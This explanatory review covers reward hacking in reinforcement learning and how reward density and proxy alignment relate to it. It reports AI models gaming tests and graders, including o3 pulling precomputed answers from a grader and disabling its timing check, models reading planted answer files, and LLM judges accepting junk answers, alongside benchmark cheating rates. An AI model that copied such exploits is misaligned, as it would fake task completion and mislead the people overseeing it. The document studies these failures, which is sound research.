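# How reward density and alignment with the true objective affect reward hacking in reinforcement learning

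## Proxy rewards, true objectives and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts toward behaviour that scored well. Engineers use it to build programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, write software. A common failure is reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, in which the program earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted.

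Two properties of the score might affect how common reward hacking is. Density is how often the score rewards the agent, and alignment is how closely the score tracks the designer's goal.

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of every boat in a racing game. The agent takes an action, such as steering left, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number and is often zero. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run from start to end, such as one race.

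The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually count later rewards for less, using a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. If the reward at step t is r with the subscript t, then the return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 100 steps adds only about 3.7 to the return. Training looks for a policy with a high average return. In one common family of methods, the algorithm runs the current policy, checks which actions came before high returns, and makes those actions more likely, often repeating this process millions of times. The designer's intentions affect this process only through the reward numbers.

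The true objective is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it during training. The proxy reward is the reward the agent trains on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the difference with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. Suppose the proxy counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen. This is harmless in the sense that no cleaning plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, however, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if, as in this case, it reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies.

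### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the first-hand account of the best-known case of reward hacking, which occurred in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

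The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as the targets reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent more than human players on average. Finishing the race was the true objective, the game's score was the proxy reward, and circling the lagoon was the exploit, meaning the specific behaviour an agent uses to hack a reward.

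Circling can earn an agent more than finishing because a small reward that repeats can easily outweigh a large one that comes late and only once. In an invented example, finishing gives 10 points once, at step 100, while a loop gives one point every ten steps for as long as the agent keeps circling. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, finishing is worth 3.7 points and the endless loop is worth about 9.5. The designer would have to raise the reward for finishing to about 26 points to make the two equal.

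OpenAI concluded that designers often fall back on proxies that are imperfect but easy to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review from the AI company DeepMind, presents the targets in the same case as badly designed reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. By OpenAI's own account, though, the targets were not an addition but the way the game already kept score. The disagreement matters here because the boat's reward was both frequent and a poor guide to who was winning the race, and we cannot tell from one case whether one of these properties caused the problem or both were needed.

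### Reward hacking in language models

Unlike language models, the boat agent had no concept of what a race is for, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 on software development and AI research tasks. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, where o3 hacked in every run of one task.

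In one example, METR asked o3 to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its code searched the grading program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that allowed the grader to measure running time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

These were tests, so cheating earned o3 no reward. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what o3 had learned in training, where similar tricks were presumably rewarded. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second collection because it could read the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR did not separate the two explanations.

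Newer models still do this, at widely varying rates. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult assignments and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. One assignment was to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contained the coordinates. The cheating score, averaged over ten task categories, ranged from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7.

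Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists lower rates. In its November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives Claude Opus 5.5's rate on the same test as 4.1 percent, which is well under half its CheatBench score. A model's reward hacking rate depends on the tasks and on how cheating is counted, so it means little without that information.

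### What density and alignment might do

Reward density is the share of an agent's possible steps that earn a reward above the usual baseline. Rewarding a runner only at the finish line of a race is sparse, while rewarding them every few metres is dense. Proxy alignment is how closely the proxy reward's ranking of behaviours matches the true objective's ranking. Experiments need more exact measures, but these definitions show why reasonable people could expect opposite results.

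Sparse rewards can make a task hard to learn. If a task requires twenty correct left-or-right choices in a row and gives a reward only at the end, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million episodes. Until it does, every return is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A small reward for each correct choice lets the agent learn the route one turn at a time. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) states more generally that agents often need dense, informative rewards to discover a sparse goal within a practical training budget. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning environments, connects density to the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. An agent whose dense rewards guide it to the goal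 might then have little reason to exploit the proxy instead.

The boat race suggests the reverse. Each additional intermediate reward is another one an agent might collect without reaching the goal, and if the reward renews itself, the agent has an incentive to return for it. Krakovna and colleagues warn that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best, unless they take a particular mathematical form. Rewards that help an agent quickly learn to reach the goal can also help it learn, just as quickly, to repeat a loop that earns reward. The risk of hacking therefore depends largely on whether the agent can earn an intermediate reward without making progress, or earn the same one twice.

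One would expect a proxy closer to the true objective to leave less to exploit. In the cleaning example, the attic-only reward reverses the ranking of exactly one pair of plans, and rewarding bedroom cleaning as well removes that reversal. Krakovna and colleagues describe a messier case, in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. If the reward had also required the top face to be above the bottom face, flipping the block would have earned nothing. Also requiring the red block to line up with the blue one would have ruled out other tricks.

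But a better proxy might only postpone the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good learning algorithm may exploit even a slight error in the reward by finding an intricate solution far from the intended one. A weaker algorithm would miss that solution and might end up closer to what the designer wanted. If so, designers need to watch optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how effectively training pushes the proxy reward upward. Skalse and colleagues raise the related worry that an agent may behave in simple, good ways early in training, leading its designers to trust the proxy, and then get worse at the real task as training continues.

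To tell these two expectations apart, an experimenter has to vary the amount of training or the learning algorithm. If a closer proxy leaves less to exploit, agents that learn from it should hack less at every stage of training. If it only delays hacking, its advantage should shrink as training continues or as the algorithm improves.

Density and alignment are also hard to change separately. Adding checkpoints to a race, for example, makes the reward denser but may also change which behaviour earns the most. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which both properties significantly affected hacking frequency, measured as the percentage of episodes that contain hacking. Judging whether that result holds, and for which kinds of reward, requires examining the experimental design as much as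 the rewards.

### Why frequency matters

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no proxy is safe from hacking if the agent can follow any policy, including those that choose between actions at random. If a proxy never reverses the true order of any two of these policies, then either the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, or all policies are equally good under one of the two. The cleaning robot's two-room reward is an exception only because the example allows a short list of fixed plans and no random choice among them.

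An agent could therefore hack nearly any proxy reward used in practice, so knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't help a designer choose between two of them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call for experiments on the factors that affect how likely and how severe hacking is.

Reward hacking rates differ between designs, sometimes by a lot. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 language models on multi-step computer tasks that contained natural shortcuts. One task, picking out certain records from a large log file, takes roughly eight operations to do honestly. In one run, o3 found a leftover file that already listed the answers and copied them in two operations. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, o3 did the work. Across the benchmark, changes of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a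 relative reduction of 87.7 percent, without making the models worse at the tasks. This shows that designers can make hacking much rarer even when they cannot make it impossible. However, Thaman changed the test environment and left the models' training rewards alone, so the result doesn't measure the effects of reward density or alignment.

Even low cheating rates are worth reducing. Gray Swan, quoted by TechRadar, argues for aiming very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If the November figures carried over to a thousand everyday tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about eight of them and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on about 186.

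Repetition matters even more during training, because each time an exploit earns more reward than the agent's usual behaviour, the algorithm makes the agent more likely to use it again. An exploit that the agent stumbles on in one out of a hundred early episodes has many chances to be reinforced, while training may well end before the agent finds one that turns up once in ten million episodes.

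## Measuring reward density, proxy alignment and hacking frequency

To test whether reward density and proxy alignment affect hacking frequency, researchers have to measure all three. Their methods differ, so two studies of "dense" rewards and "hacking" may have measured different things.

### Reward density

Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define density by counting transitions. A transition is one possible step in the environment, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. Most transitions usually pay the same baseline reward, typically zero. If E is the set of all transitions and E⁺ is the set of those that pay more than the baseline, the density is

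$$D = \frac{|E^+|}{|E|}$$

A reward is called sparse when its density, D, is above zero but far below one. This definition sets no cut-off between sparse and dense rewards, so we can only use it to say that one reward is denser than another.

In an example corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, the agent starts in cell 0, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal in cell 5. In each of the other five cells it can move left or right, which gives ten transitions. Moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. A reward given only for reaching the goal is nonzero on one transition, the step from cell 4 to cell 5, so its density is 0.1. A reward for every step toward the goal is nonzero on five, so its density is 0.5.

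This formula counts each transition once, however often the agent takes it. Suppose an agent makes 100 moves in the corridor over several episodes, 60 to the right and 40 to the left, and reaches the goal four times. It receives the arrival reward on 4 percent of its moves and the step reward on 60 percent. An agent that always moves right receives them on 20 and 100 percent of its moves. The density is the same for both agents, but how often they receive rewards also depends on their policies.

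Molinghen and Lenaerts introduced the formula to show that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. In one experiment, an agent moved at random through a small grid with 101 transitions. Three of them led to the goal and gave a reward, so the density was about 0.030. They then blocked up to four of the unrewarded transitions, which raised the density to as much as 0.031. The agent reached the goal less often as the density rose, because the blocked transitions had been useful for getting there. The experiment shows that a task can become denser and harder at once. But we learn little from it about whether rewarding an agent more often helps, because the change in density was tiny and came from removing transitions.

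In another experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts varied the timing of a reward while keeping reward density fixed. Teams of agents had to cross laser beams to reach an exit, and one agent could block a beam for the others. Crossing a beam originally brought no reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts added one for each agent's first crossing of each beam, given either immediately or one to four steps later. On average over 30 seeds (random starting conditions), the shorter the delay, the better the agents learned to reach the exit.

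What the reward is for also matters. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, where any step off the path sent the agent back. One scheme rewarded progress along the path. Another, matched to it in density, rewarded stepping onto tiles the agent already knew. With these rewards alone, agents using a memory design called RetNet succeeded 75 percent of the time under the first scheme and 7 percent under the second, compared with 16 percent when only success was rewarded. The second scheme's rewards were too small to change which policy was best, yet agents did worse with them than with no intermediate reward. Those rewards were also 128 times smaller than the first scheme's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what was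 rewarded. Malegaonkar and colleagues call the first scheme "aligned", meaning that it helps the agent learn what it needs to remember, which is different from ranking behaviours as the true objective would.

Other researchers define density and sparsity differently. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) generates artificial problems in which an agent earns a reward by visiting states in a particular order, and defines density as the fraction of possible sequences that earn a reward. With six states and sequences of three different states, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences, so a density of 0.25 means that 30 of them are rewarded. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) controls sparsity by setting a random share of the reward values to zero. The remaining values may be penalties. Suppose the corridor's designer subtracted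 0.01 points for every move except the last. No reward value would be zero, so the reward would not be sparse by this definition. By Molinghen and Lenaerts's formula, the baseline would become −0.01 and the density would still be 0.1.

In language-model training, the usual reward is one score for a whole response. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses density to mean how finely the feedback is spread over the response, for example with separate scores for each reasoning step. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, use the word more broadly. They trained models to produce a line from a film. Their sparse reward gave credit only if the response contained the exact line. Their dense reward depended on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the response into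 that line, so it gave partial credit, but as a single score at the end. On a mathematics problem, they gave credit for intermediate steps and called that dense too.

Shihab and colleagues compare dense and sparse rewards without giving a formula for either, so it is hard to tell which of these quantities their result on density is about.

### Proxy alignment

Measuring alignment means comparing how two rewards score the same policies. A useful tool for this is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. For a policy π, Karwowski and colleagues define it as

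$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

where P is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Take an agent that always moves right in the corridor, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its occupancy is 1 for moving right in cell 0, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 for moving right in the next four cells, and zero for every move left. The policy's average return, J, is each occupancy multiplied by the reward for that action, all added up:

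$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

This gives 0.66 if arrival pays one point and 4.10 if every step toward the goal pays one point.

A policy in the corridor is now a list of ten numbers, and so is a reward. We can treat the reward as a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training as an attempt to move the policy as far as possible in that direction. An agent can leave a cell only as often as it enters it, so the ten occupancies cannot vary independently, and policies in the corridor differ along only five dimensions. Any part of a reward that lies outside these dimensions makes no difference to which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project the proxy reward and the true reward onto the dimensions along which policies can differ, and use the angle between the projections to measure how far apart the rewards are.

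This projected angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. The angle between a reward and its double, for example, is zero. At 180 degrees, the rewards rank policies in opposite orders. The angle between the arrival reward and the step reward in the corridor is about 137 degrees when γ is 0.9, because arriving ends the episode and so cuts off further step rewards. The denser step reward is therefore a poor proxy for arrival, even though it is given only for steps in the right direction.

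*STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances between rewards that includes the projected angle. Every distance in the family agrees with the angle up to constant factors and gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most true return that training on the proxy could lose. However, calculating the angle exactly requires knowing the true reward and how every action changes the state, which is possible in a corridor but not for a language model or a robot in a kitchen.

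Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a measure that needs only a sample of behaviour. They choose a base policy, look at the states and actions it visits, and calculate the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over those visits:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right]$$

Here R is the true reward, and m and σ are its mean and standard deviation under the base policy. Symbols with a tilde are the same quantities for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers pick a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do.

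The correlation between the step reward and the arrival reward depends on the agent's policy. The agent that wanders through the corridor takes 60 steps right and 40 steps left in 100 moves and arrives four times, which gives a correlation of 0.17, ignoring discounting. If the agent instead spends most of its time going back and forth, taking 505 steps right and 495 steps left in 1,000 moves and arriving twice, the correlation falls to 0.04.

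These two rewards correlate positively across individual moves because every arrival at the goal is also a step toward it. But the angle between them, which compares whole policies, is well above 90 degrees because the policy that collects the most step reward never reaches the goal. A designer who checked only the correlation would think the step reward was a weak but acceptable proxy.

### Unhackable proxies

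Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard than a small angle or a positive correlation. The reversed pair that makes a proxy hackable, in their terms, consists of two policies π and π′, from whatever set the agent can follow, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. It can still score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one above the other.

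Small changes in the true reward can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose the cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. But if the owner values a clean kitchen at 3 points, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which total 2.5. The proxy is now hackable because it gives 1 point for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

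The robot has only eight plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, if at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all equally.

A simplified version of their argument shows why no such proxy remains once the agent can follow any policy, including random ones. If neither reward scores all policies equally, an unhackable proxy and the true reward must share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose both returns are scaled from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and some other policy scores 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. A policy that tosses a coin at the start of the episode and then follows either the best or the worst policy throughout scores 0.5 on both. It scores higher than the other policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which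 makes the proxy hackable. A suitably biased coin gives the same result for any policy whose two scores differ. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same scaled score as the true reward does, so the two rank all policies identically.

That argument relies on an agent that remembers its coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents that choose afresh in each state. The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy return, or only policies that nearly always take one preferred action in each state. Any projected angle above zero makes the proxy hackable.

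Laidlaw and colleagues consider this standard too restrictive to be useful. Skalse and colleagues, who themselves call it "arguably too strict", suggest two ways to relax it. One is to ignore reversals when the two policies' true returns are nearly equal. The other is to count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order, taking into account how likely training is to encounter them. The second would make hackability a matter of degree, but it would require estimating those probabilities.

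### Hacking frequency

The most direct measure of hacking frequency is the share of episodes in which the agent hacks. Shihab and colleagues report 21.3 percent for 2,156 episodes labelled by experts and 23.7 percent for their full collection of 15,247. Most labels in the full collection came from software that flagged an episode when at least three of six detectors agreed. When compared with the expert labels, 78.4 percent of the software's flags were correct, and it detected 81.7 percent of the real cases. At those error rates, it would flag about 22.2 percent of episodes if 21.3 percent contained hacking. False alarms and misses nearly cancel out in this total, but they might not when we compare two rewards. One of the six detectors checks for a drop in the correlation between proxy and true reward, so changing a proxy's alignment could change how often that detector raises a flag, even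 if the agent hacked no more than before.

Researchers often measure hacking in language models by counting responses, and they have to decide which responses to include. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and defines a hack as a wrong answer that the checker accepts. It distinguishes the share of hacks among all responses from the share among accepted ones. Suppose that early in training the checker accepts 20 of 100 responses, of which 10 are hacks, and later it accepts 60 of 100, of which 15 are hacks. Hacks have risen from 10 to 15 percent of all responses but fallen from 50 to 25 percent of accepted ones.

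The measured hack rate also depends on the length of the unit being counted. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games and had models play several games in a row. They counted the whole series as hacked if the model cheated in any one game. If a model cheated independently in 10 percent of games, 27 percent of its three-game series would count as hacked. Roth and colleagues found that once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, so hacks cluster in the same series and the real gap between the per-game and per-series rates is smaller.

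A second approach is to count the training runs that end in hacking, which requires a rule for what qualifies. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using another model to judge its answers. Some judge models accepted junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Every ten training steps, the researchers collected 200 answers and measured the share that were wrong, matched a known junk pattern and were accepted by the judge. They counted a run as exploited if the share for any single pattern was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks.

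By this rule, agents exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues had first taught the model to produce the junk patterns some of the time, so these are not natural rates. They saw no exploitation in three control runs without that preparation.

Counting hacked episodes and counting hacked runs can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented example below, researchers train ten agents on each of two rewards and test every agent on 100 episodes. They count a run as hacked if the agent hacks in more than half of its test episodes.

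| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes with hacking | 10 in every run | 80 in one run, none in the other nine |
| Share of all episodes | 10% | 8% |
| Share of runs that end in hacking | 0% | 10% |

Reward A looks worse than reward B if we count episodes, but better if we count runs. Someone who plans to train a single agent and use it widely might reasonably care more about the count of runs, because a one-in-ten chance of getting an agent that hacks most of the time could be worse than getting one that hacks occasionally.

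*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, advises against pooling published hacking rates into one figure. It recommends that researchers state what they counted, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the agent could see the tests or scoring code. An average can hide large differences even within one benchmark. Across the 12 models that Roth and colleagues tested, the average hack rate was 3.8 percent for tampering with an opponent's instructions and 34.8 percent for exploiting a planted bug.

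A third measure is how often, across pairs of a proxy and a true objective, training on the proxy eventually lowers the true return. Karwowski and colleagues measure the drop from the highest true return reached at any level of optimisation pressure to the true return at full pressure. They found a drop in 19.3 percent of their experiments on randomly generated problems. This method counts any drop, however small, and does not require anyone to inspect what the agent did. But the figure depends on which pairs the researchers generate, and it does not measure how common hacking is among the proxies that designers write.

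Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the trained agent with a reference policy, usually the same base policy they use to calculate the correlation. They call it reward hacking when the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, but the agent trained on the proxy has a lower true return than that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. A proxy can rank many policies in the wrong order without this counting as reward hacking, as long as training on it produces a policy better than the reference.

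These last two counts can give different results for the same run. Suppose the reference policy has a true return of 0.3, and training on the proxy raises the agent's true return to 0.8 before it falls back to 0.6. Karwowski and colleagues would record a drop of 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues would record no hacking, because the agent's true return is still twice the reference policy's. If their reference policy had a true return of 0.7, they would count the same run as reward hacking.

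## Distance between proxy and goal in exactly solved decision problems

In small decision problems, unlike in work with robots and language models, a computer that knows every state and the effect of every action can calculate the best policy for any reward. The agent therefore doesn't have to find an exploit by chance before learning it. If some rewards still lead to more hacking than others, the difference must come from which behavior they reward, since none of them is harder to learn from. Karwowski and colleagues ran thousands of such calculations. They also gave a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy can raise the true return at first and then lower it.

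### Why the true return rises and then falls

Suppose a cleaning robot decides each day whether to vacuum the hall and whether to vacuum the plant pots, which removes the soil. The owner values a clean hall at 2 points and the loss of the soil at −1 point. The proxy reward is the amount of dirt collected, which is 2 points for the hall and 1 for the pots. If the robot vacuums the hall with probability x and the pots with probability y, its average true return is 2x − y and its average proxy return is 2x + y.

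Every policy is then a point in a square with sides x and y, each running from 0 to 1. The corners are the four policies without randomness, such as always vacuuming the hall and never doing the pots. Larger problems have the same structure in more dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a record of how often it takes each action in each state, and show that the policies together fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Its corners are again the policies without randomness. The number of dimensions is the number of states multiplied by one less than the number of actions, which gives 2 for the robot and 784 for a 14-by-14 grid with five actions.

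A return changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this shape, so each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest. The best policy is the point farthest in that direction. Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which always moves the policy in the available direction that raises the proxy return fastest. They expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

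The robot starts by tossing a coin for each choice, so x and y are both 0.5 and its true return is 0.5. Its proxy return rises fastest if x grows twice as fast as y. The true return rises too, because the extra hall cleaning is worth more than the lost soil. When x reaches 1, y has reached 0.75 and the true return is 1.25. The robot now always vacuums the hall, so it can raise the proxy return only by vacuuming the pots more often. The path then follows the edge of the square until y is 1. Along this edge, the proxy return rises from 2.75 to 3 and the true return falls from 1.25 to 1.

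The angle between the two rewards is about 53 degrees. Whenever this angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the boundary, the true return always rises at first, because a step in the proxy's direction also moves partly in the true reward's direction. This is no longer guaranteed once training reaches the boundary, because the path can then follow only the part of the proxy's direction that lies along the boundary, and this part may point away from the true reward.

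Whether it can do so depends on the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and the angle φ between the proxy and a line pointing straight out through the boundary. After the turn, the path is 90° − φ away from the proxy's direction, so it is at most θ + 90° − φ away from the true reward's direction. The true return falls only if that total is above 90°, which requires θ to be larger than φ. The robot meets this condition, with θ at 53° and φ at 27°. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the true reward might differ from the proxy in the other direction. For example, an owner who wanted the soil removed would gain from the last stretch.

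A small θ is therefore safer, since fewer boundaries can turn the path the wrong way. Karwowski and colleagues measure the size of a fall by the normalised drop height:

$$\text{NDH} = \max_{\lambda} J_{\text{true}}(\pi_\lambda) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1)$$

Here λ is the optimisation pressure, from 0 to 1, and π_λ is the policy that training produces at that pressure. The returns are first scaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The table shows how the robot's true return changes when we change only the points that the proxy gives for the pots.

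| Proxy points for hall and pots | Angle to true reward | Highest true return | Final true return | Normalised drop height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −0.5 | 13° | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 0.2 | 32° | 1.45 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 1 | 53° | 1.25 | 1 | 0.08 |

A proxy within about 27 degrees of the true reward leads the robot to the owner's favourite policy without any fall in true reward. At 32 and 53 degrees, the robot ends up vacuuming the pots every day. The fall is larger at 32 degrees because the better proxy first takes the robot to a higher peak. Drop height measures how much true reward is lost by training past the peak, so it can make the better of two proxies look worse even when both lead to the same final policy.

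More optimisation pressure makes a fall in true return more likely because the path meets one boundary after another. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy return per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the path to the next. This means φ shrinks, and the proxy points more directly at each new boundary. If φ is down to 5 degrees late in training, even a proxy only 10 degrees from the true reward could turn the path towards lower true return. The risk is greatest when the agent's behaviour changes a lot for a small gain in proxy return.

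### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. If a designer knows an upper bound on θ, training should stop as soon as the proxy return gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the rate in the open interior. For the robot, sin θ is 0.8 and proxy return along the edge grows at only 45 percent of the interior rate, so training stops at the turn, where the true return is highest.

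Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point gives the best worst-case true return of any point along the path, across all true rewards within the bound. In their experiments, the true return never fell when they used this rule. But stopping early also missed improvements in true return that further training would have produced. The average loss ranged from about 10 percent in randomly generated problems to about 44 percent in a grid with a cliff along one edge.

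A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Karwowski and colleagues posted a summary, had predicted that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. In the commenter's example, an agent playing the video game Mario earns points for moving right. A little training would make Mario more likely to fall into the first pit than random button-pressing would. A rule that had to allow for a designer who wanted Mario in the pit would stop training before Mario learned to jump over it. Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle rules out true rewards so different from the proxy. That answers the example, but the designer still needs a way to obtain the bound, and the losses of 10 to 44 percent occurred even though the rule used an accurate angle.

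### Falls in randomly generated problems

To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated four types of problem. The first type was a square grid in which the agent could move up, down, left or right, or wait. The second was a grid with a cliff, where a step next to the edge carried a risk of slipping off. The third had random transitions between as many as 512 states. The fourth was a branching tree in which half of the final branches ended the episode and half led back to the start. Most states carried random penalties, and states that ended the episode usually carried random positive rewards.

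For each problem they drew two random rewards and set a fraction of the values in both to zero. The fraction ranged from 10 to 90 percent. One reward served as the true reward, R₀. They then mixed in more and more of the other, R₁, to make a series of ten proxies:

$$R_t = (1-t)\,R_0 + t\,R_1$$

At t = 0 the proxy is the true reward, and at t = 1 it is an independently drawn reward. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, so the series covers a wide range of angles between the proxy and the true reward.

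The researchers used value iteration instead of training agents by trial and error. Value iteration starts from rough estimates of how good each state is and repeatedly corrects them using the known effects of every action. To vary optimisation pressure, the researchers calculated policies with different amounts of randomness, using two methods. One added a bonus for unpredictable choices, scaled by a number α. The other calculated the value of each action and made better actions more likely, choosing almost at random when α was large and almost always taking the best action when α was near zero. For both methods, they defined the pressure λ as e to the power −α.

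For the cleaning robot, the two methods give the same policies. The true return rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 1.09 when α is 0.6, then falls to 1 as α approaches zero. The peak is lower than under steepest ascent because the robot's choices about the hall and the pots become less random at the same time.

True return fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 results. Exploration played no part, so these falls came entirely from the difference between the two rewards, not from an agent failing to find the intended behaviour or finding an exploit first.

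A collection with fewer close mixtures would probably give a figure higher than 19.3 percent. Most of the falls were small, and their frequency dropped rapidly with size. Value iteration stopped at a tolerance of 0.001, so some of the smallest falls might be numerical error. The results are also less independent than their number would imply. The counts in the paper are consistent with about 1,520 problems, each with ten proxies and two ways of setting the pressure, and the two ways gave nearly the same results.

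### Angle, discounting and sparsity

Several properties changed at once in the first experiment, which made their effects hard to separate. Karwowski and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up that changed one property at a time, using randomly generated problems with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions. The table gives the correlation of each property with the normalised drop height. R² is the share of the variation in drop height that a straight-line fit explains.

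| Property | Correlation, r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Sparsity setting | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Number of states | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The angle had the strongest relationship with the size of the fall, but it explained only 8 percent of the variation. If the angles are in radians, the fitted line gives an average fall of 0.011 at 45 degrees and 0.030 at 90 degrees, on a scale where the gap between the worst and best policies is 1. A straight line may summarize this relationship poorly, because the geometry predicts no fall until the angle passes a threshold that differs from problem to problem, and because a closer proxy can have a higher peak to fall from, as the robot's did.

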